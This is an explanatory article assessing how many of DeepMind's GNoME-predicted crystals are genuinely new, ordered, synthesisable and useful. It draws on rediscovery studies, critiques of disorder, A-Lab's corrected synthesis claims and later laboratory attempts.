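Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, looked for outright rediscoveries among GNoME's predictions. Their software takes an ordered crystal, derives the more symmetrical, disordered crystals it could have come from, and searches the ICSD for them. It matched only 0.73% of 50,000 GNoME entries to a known disordered crystal, compared with 23% of a standard set of Materials Project crystals, many of which are ordered stand-ins for disordered compounds.

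Yamazaki and colleagues call the GNoME figure a lower bound, because a disordered crystal can be matched only if someone has already made and catalogued it. The method also does not focus on orderings that need a larger repeating unit. The low figure is consistent with the estimate that most of the list is disordered, because a mixed terbium–samarium compound, for example, can be disordered but unreported.

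A comparison of formulas supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it seems to. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 publicly released GNoME crystals with ICSD entries from after 1980. None had the same formula as a known compound, and only 3.6% had the same set of elements. But 76.8% had a familiar ratio of atoms, such as the 1:1:3 of a perovskite.

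A result near zero was almost guaranteed because DeepMind had excluded many ICSD compositions from its search. The comparison can also miss disordered compounds because they often have fractional formulas, like Ge₃.₉Nb₂₀.₄Rh₅.₉ in the table above. Nguyen and colleagues add that DeepMind selected the 5,000 crystals by a rule it has not fully described, so the percentages do not apply to the whole list.

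They also measured how close each structure was to groups of structures known by 2010. About 36% of the GNoME sample fell within such a group, the same share as for the Materials Project's predicted crystals. For compounds that experimenters reported after 2010, the share was 61%. On this measure, GNoME's crystals are about as unusual as those from older computational searches.

### How useful the compounds might be

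Merchant and colleagues screened their discoveries for three uses. The number of known stable layered materials, which are of interest for electronics and energy storage, rose from about 1,000 to about 52,000. A search for solids that conduct lithium ions found 528 candidates, 25 times as many as an earlier study. A third search added 15 lithium–manganese oxides to nine known candidates for replacing the lithium cobalt oxide in rechargeable batteries. These compounds are worth investigating, but being listed does not mean that they work.

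Cheetham and Seshadri object to GNoME's examples of lithium conductors. Solid conductors could replace the flammable liquid electrolyte that carries ions between a battery's electrodes. The examples contain "soft" negative ions such as telluride and iodide, whose electron clouds deform easily. This lets lithium move through the crystal, but soft ions also react at the voltages inside a battery. "Hard" ions such as oxide and fluoride resist these reactions but hold lithium more tightly. The objection covers the examples in the GNoME paper, not all 528 candidates.

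They also found 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, which appears in about 6,750 entries. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up 11% of the list. They inflate the headline number, but anyone searching for a practical material can easily filter them out.

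Disorder is harder to filter out, and it can change a material's properties. For example, only a crystal without a centre of symmetry can be piezoelectric, meaning it generates a voltage when squeezed. A search for piezoelectric materials could select the ordered TbSmSeO₂, but a disordered sample would have a centre of symmetry and so would not be piezoelectric. The University of Bayreuth warned that the vast majority of GNoME's materials could have markedly different properties from those predicted. Jakob and colleagues are more measured in the paper itself, saying that the ordered form can still be used to estimate a disordered material's properties to some extent.

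### Replies and concessions

Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method's overall compositions were credible and called it impressive that the search could find new members of a complex family of alloys that includes Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈. They expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds but had not found any. They mainly recommended building basic chemical knowledge into the method, such as the similarity of the rare-earth elements, and checking candidates against known structures before announcing them.

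They also argued that a compound becomes a "material" only when it shows some function, so GNoME had proposed compounds but had not discovered any materials. The dispute is partly about the word "material", since DeepMind was counting crystals that calculations placed on the convex hull.

In its 2025 feature *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?*, Nature reported that Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the GNoME paper's lead authors, accepted that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered. Cubuk, who had by then left DeepMind to found the materials company Periodic Labs, said the tool's main purpose was to point researchers towards promising compounds for further study. A DeepMind spokesperson responded that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds, and that GNoME's structures had helped guide the synthesis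 of several new caesium compounds.

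## What laboratories have made

The "more than 700" compounds that DeepMind's spokesperson mentioned are 736 crystals that chemists made and reported without help from GNoME. Other laboratories have tried to make predicted crystals, but they have mostly used predictions from databases other than GNoME.

### Crystals that chemists made independently

Experimenters kept making new crystals while GNoME's search ran. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 structures in the ICSD match stable crystals that GNoME had found independently. Examples in Merchant and Cubuk's announcement include Li₄MgGe₂S₇, an optical material, and Mo₅GeB₂, a potential superconductor.

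Experimenters and GNoME's search reached the same structures separately, so the matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real compounds, but no evidence that it led anyone to one.

The 736 matches don't give a success rate either. They are about 0.2% of the 381,000 stable crystals, but chemists have never attempted most of the rest, and the ICSD does not record failed attempts. A compound that formed with its elements mixed would usually not match its ordered prediction, so it would be missing from the count. Merchant and Cubuk generalise from the cases that worked when they take the 736 to show that GNoME's predictions "accurately reflect reality".

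Merchant and colleagues also compared GNoME's database with the 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since DeepMind's snapshot. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them, or 69%, and the structures agreed in 91% of those cases. But the Materials Project adds calculated compounds as well as experimental ones, so some of this agreement may be between two sets of calculations.

*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the longer list of 554,054 crystals with the ICSD and found seventeen that experimenters had recently made. The syntheses come from eleven papers. Four of the crystals are versions of one ruthenium oxide with different rare-earth metals, all from the same paper, so the seventeen are not all independent confirmations. Eight of the crystals are in papers from 2024. The other nine are in papers from 2022 and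 2023 and could overlap with the original 736.

Xin and colleagues mainly tried to predict which GNoME crystals a laboratory could make. They trained two neural networks on known structures. One uses a crystal's formula, its symmetry and the positions each element occupies, and the other uses the full structure. Only 92,310 crystals, or 17% of the list, passed both tests, compared with 11 of the 17 that experimenters had made. Real compounds therefore seem more likely to pass, although six failed. Some of the 17 may have been in the training data, because Xin and colleagues tuned the second network on ICSD structures from the same years.

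The 92,310 crystals would not necessarily all form as predicted, because neither network can handle disorder. Of the 55,619 four-element crystals that passed, 39,067 contain at least three metals, including two whose radii are within 15% of each other. Metals that close in size may well share positions in the crystal, which would make it disordered.

### Berkeley's robot laboratory

A-Lab is a laboratory at Berkeley in which robots make inorganic powders with little human help. The paper describing it, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), appeared in Nature on the same day as GNoME's. A-Lab's software learned from tens of thousands of published syntheses how to choose starting powders and heating conditions. Robots carry out a recipe and analyse the product, and the software revises the recipe if the target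 has not formed. The paper reports that in 17 days A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 oxide and phosphate targets. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeats this result.

A-Lab's 58 targets were predictions from the Materials Project, all on or near its convex hull. GNoME's data provided only an extra check on their stability. DeepMind's announcement can give the impression that A-Lab was making GNoME's crystals, because it introduces the work as showing how "our AI predictions can be leveraged for autonomous material synthesis". Further down, Merchant and Cubuk, who are also co-authors of the A-Lab paper, explain that the materials came from the Materials Project and the "insights on stability" from GNoME. There was no comparison group of targets that had not gone through the GNoME check, so it is impossible to tell from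 the results how much the check helped.

Chemists soon disputed whether the 41 compounds were new. In *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic materials prediction and autonomous synthesis*, Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none was. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of the critique, about two-thirds of the compounds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the ordered targets. Most of the others were already in the literature.

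The disagreement is possible because A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction, in which a ground sample scatters X-rays into a pattern of lines that depends on the arrangement of its atoms. An ordered crystal and its disordered version share the strongest lines, and order adds only weaker ones. If the two elements being ordered have nearly the same number of electrons, the extra lines are too faint to see. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculate that ordering iron and cobalt in two of their own samples would produce lines at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest one. Researchers can judge disorder from such data only by fitting both an ordered and a disordered model and comparing them, and sometimes both fit equally well.

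Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, rejected the critique. "A-Lab made the compounds that it claimed it made," he told Nature in 2025, adding that the system had no synthesis information for them. He also said that researchers typically count a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound as a success.

In January 2026 Nature published an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). The team had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed the new analysis. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 successes, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. That lowers the success rate from 41 of 58 (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%). They also said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

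The correction supports Ceder's position that A-Lab made its targets, provided that partly disordered versions count. But it withdraws the claim that the compounds were new, which Leeman and colleagues had challenged most directly.

The choice of definition matters even more for GNoME. If the statistical estimate is roughly right and about 80% of its list is disordered, most of the list would fail a test that requires the predicted order, even if laboratories could make every compound. Many of the same compounds could count as successes under Ceder's definition.

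### Attempts to make predicted compounds

Di Gianluca and colleagues applied the stricter definition to their 34 targets, counting a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Their candidates came from the Materials Project, OQMD and Alexandria (another large collection of calculated crystals), not from GNoME's list. As with GNoME's crystals, though, the evidence for them is that they lie on or near a convex hull calculated with DFT.

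| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Predicted structure | 6 |
| Different ordered structure of the same composition | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered structure | 1 |
| Several other phases instead of the target | 11 |
| Predicted structure absent, product not identified | 4 |

Three of the six in the top row were entirely new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight after a week at 1,000 °C. A fourth, YAl₃Cu₂, had a new composition, but chemists already knew its structure type from another compound of the same three elements. The other two, YSnCu and ScCrC₂, were already known. The team had checked the databases to exclude known compounds, but the Materials Project labels YSnCu "theoretical" even though it is in the ICSD.

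Several factors could explain why 11 compounds separated into other phases. The hull may have lacked a competing compound, as in the A₃B example, or the calculated energies may have been wrong. Temperature or reaction speed may also have determined the outcome.

Errors in the energies are part of the problem. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge and Ti₂Pt₈Si, the values from OQMD and Alexandria differ by about 100 meV per atom.

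Some of the predicted structures were also dynamically unstable, meaning a small shift of the atoms would lower the energy and start to turn the crystal into a different structure. A standard relaxation can miss this because the forces on the atoms may balance even in an unstable structure. Di Gianluca and colleagues tested for it with a neural network that predicts these forces. For eight of the targets, every structure below the hull was dynamically unstable, and none of the eight formed.

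Eleven targets were dynamically stable, lay below the OQMD hull and had a disorder probability below 20% according to the network of Jakob and colleagues. Eight of these 11 formed an ordered structure, and none of the other 23 did. The separation is impressive, but the team found it in these same 34 results, so it still needs to be tested on other compounds. Using these criteria as a filter would also exclude at least 84% of GNoME's list, because the network classified that share as disordered.

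Earlier attempts, which Di Gianluca and colleagues also review, had very different success rates:

- Gautier and colleagues (2015) made 15 of 16 predicted compounds with the predicted ordered structures, none of them reported before.
- Narayan and colleagues (2016) tried 15 sulfides and selenides, and none formed.
- Prein and colleagues (2025) made 7 of 16 targets from computational databases, but by their own account six of the seven were already known.

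The high success rate in the 2015 study is probably due largely to its choice of targets. Gautier and colleagues studied only one well-understood family of compounds, with 18 valence electrons per formula unit, and calculated the competing phases for each system themselves. The six products they obtained in pure form were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull. In the two groups of GNoME crystals that Aduru compared, the typical margin is about 20 meV, which is small enough that an ordinary DFT error could cancel it.

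None of these experiments gives a success rate for GNoME. The three-element compounds in the 2026 study are also simpler than many of the compounds on GNoME's list, and so less prone to disorder.

### The caesium compounds

The caesium compounds that DeepMind's spokesperson mentioned appear to be those reported in *Efficient Exploratory Synthesis of Quaternary Cesium Chlorides Guided by In Silico Predictions* (Miura, Aykol and colleagues, 2024). Five of the paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others at Japanese universities and research institutes.

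The team looked for chlorides containing caesium, a lighter alkali metal (lithium, sodium or potassium) and one other metal. They chose targets that calculations showed to be stable and that they could make from available powders. They then heated the powders in an intense X-ray beam and watched the diffraction pattern for signs of a new compound. If a target looked promising, they tried to make it in the laboratory and determined the product's structure with X-rays and neutrons.

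Some attempts failed, but the successes included one new compound, Cs₂LiIrCl₆, and new structures of two others, Cs₂LiCrCl₆ and Cs₂LiRuCl₆. In these compounds, lithium has a charge of +1 and the iridium, chromium or ruthenium has a charge of +3, so the two metals are much less likely to mix than terbium and samarium are.

In this case, unlike the 736 matches, predictions influenced what chemists tried to make. GNoME's share of the credit is less clear. In the conference talk *Scaling up materials discovery via deep learning*, Aykol (2024) credited "GNoME-predicted stabilities" with driving the experiments, but also listed the Materials Project and OQMD as sources.

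### Useful properties

Miura and colleagues mainly report crystal structures for the caesium chlorides, not useful properties. Nature says only that the compounds "might be of interest" for uses such as optoelectronics and energy storage.

The evidence of useful properties is better for the crystals that chemists made independently. Several of the papers that Xin and colleagues cite for their seventeen matches report optical measurements. KTbP₂S₆ and KDyP₂S₆ withstand intense laser light and have a moderate nonlinear optical response, which can be used to change a laser's colour. A paper on efficient blue phosphors for LEDs includes an oxide of calcium, gadolinium and gallium.

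The two sulfur compounds also show that the low symmetry of GNoME's crystals is sometimes real. Both lack a centre of symmetry, as GNoME predicted. Crystals that have one generally cannot double the frequency of laser light.

Some crystals on GNoME's list have useful properties, but the chemists who measured them had chosen the compounds without GNoME. Measuring one of the 528 lithium conductors would test more directly whether GNoME can find useful materials, because DeepMind selected those crystals in advance for a particular use.
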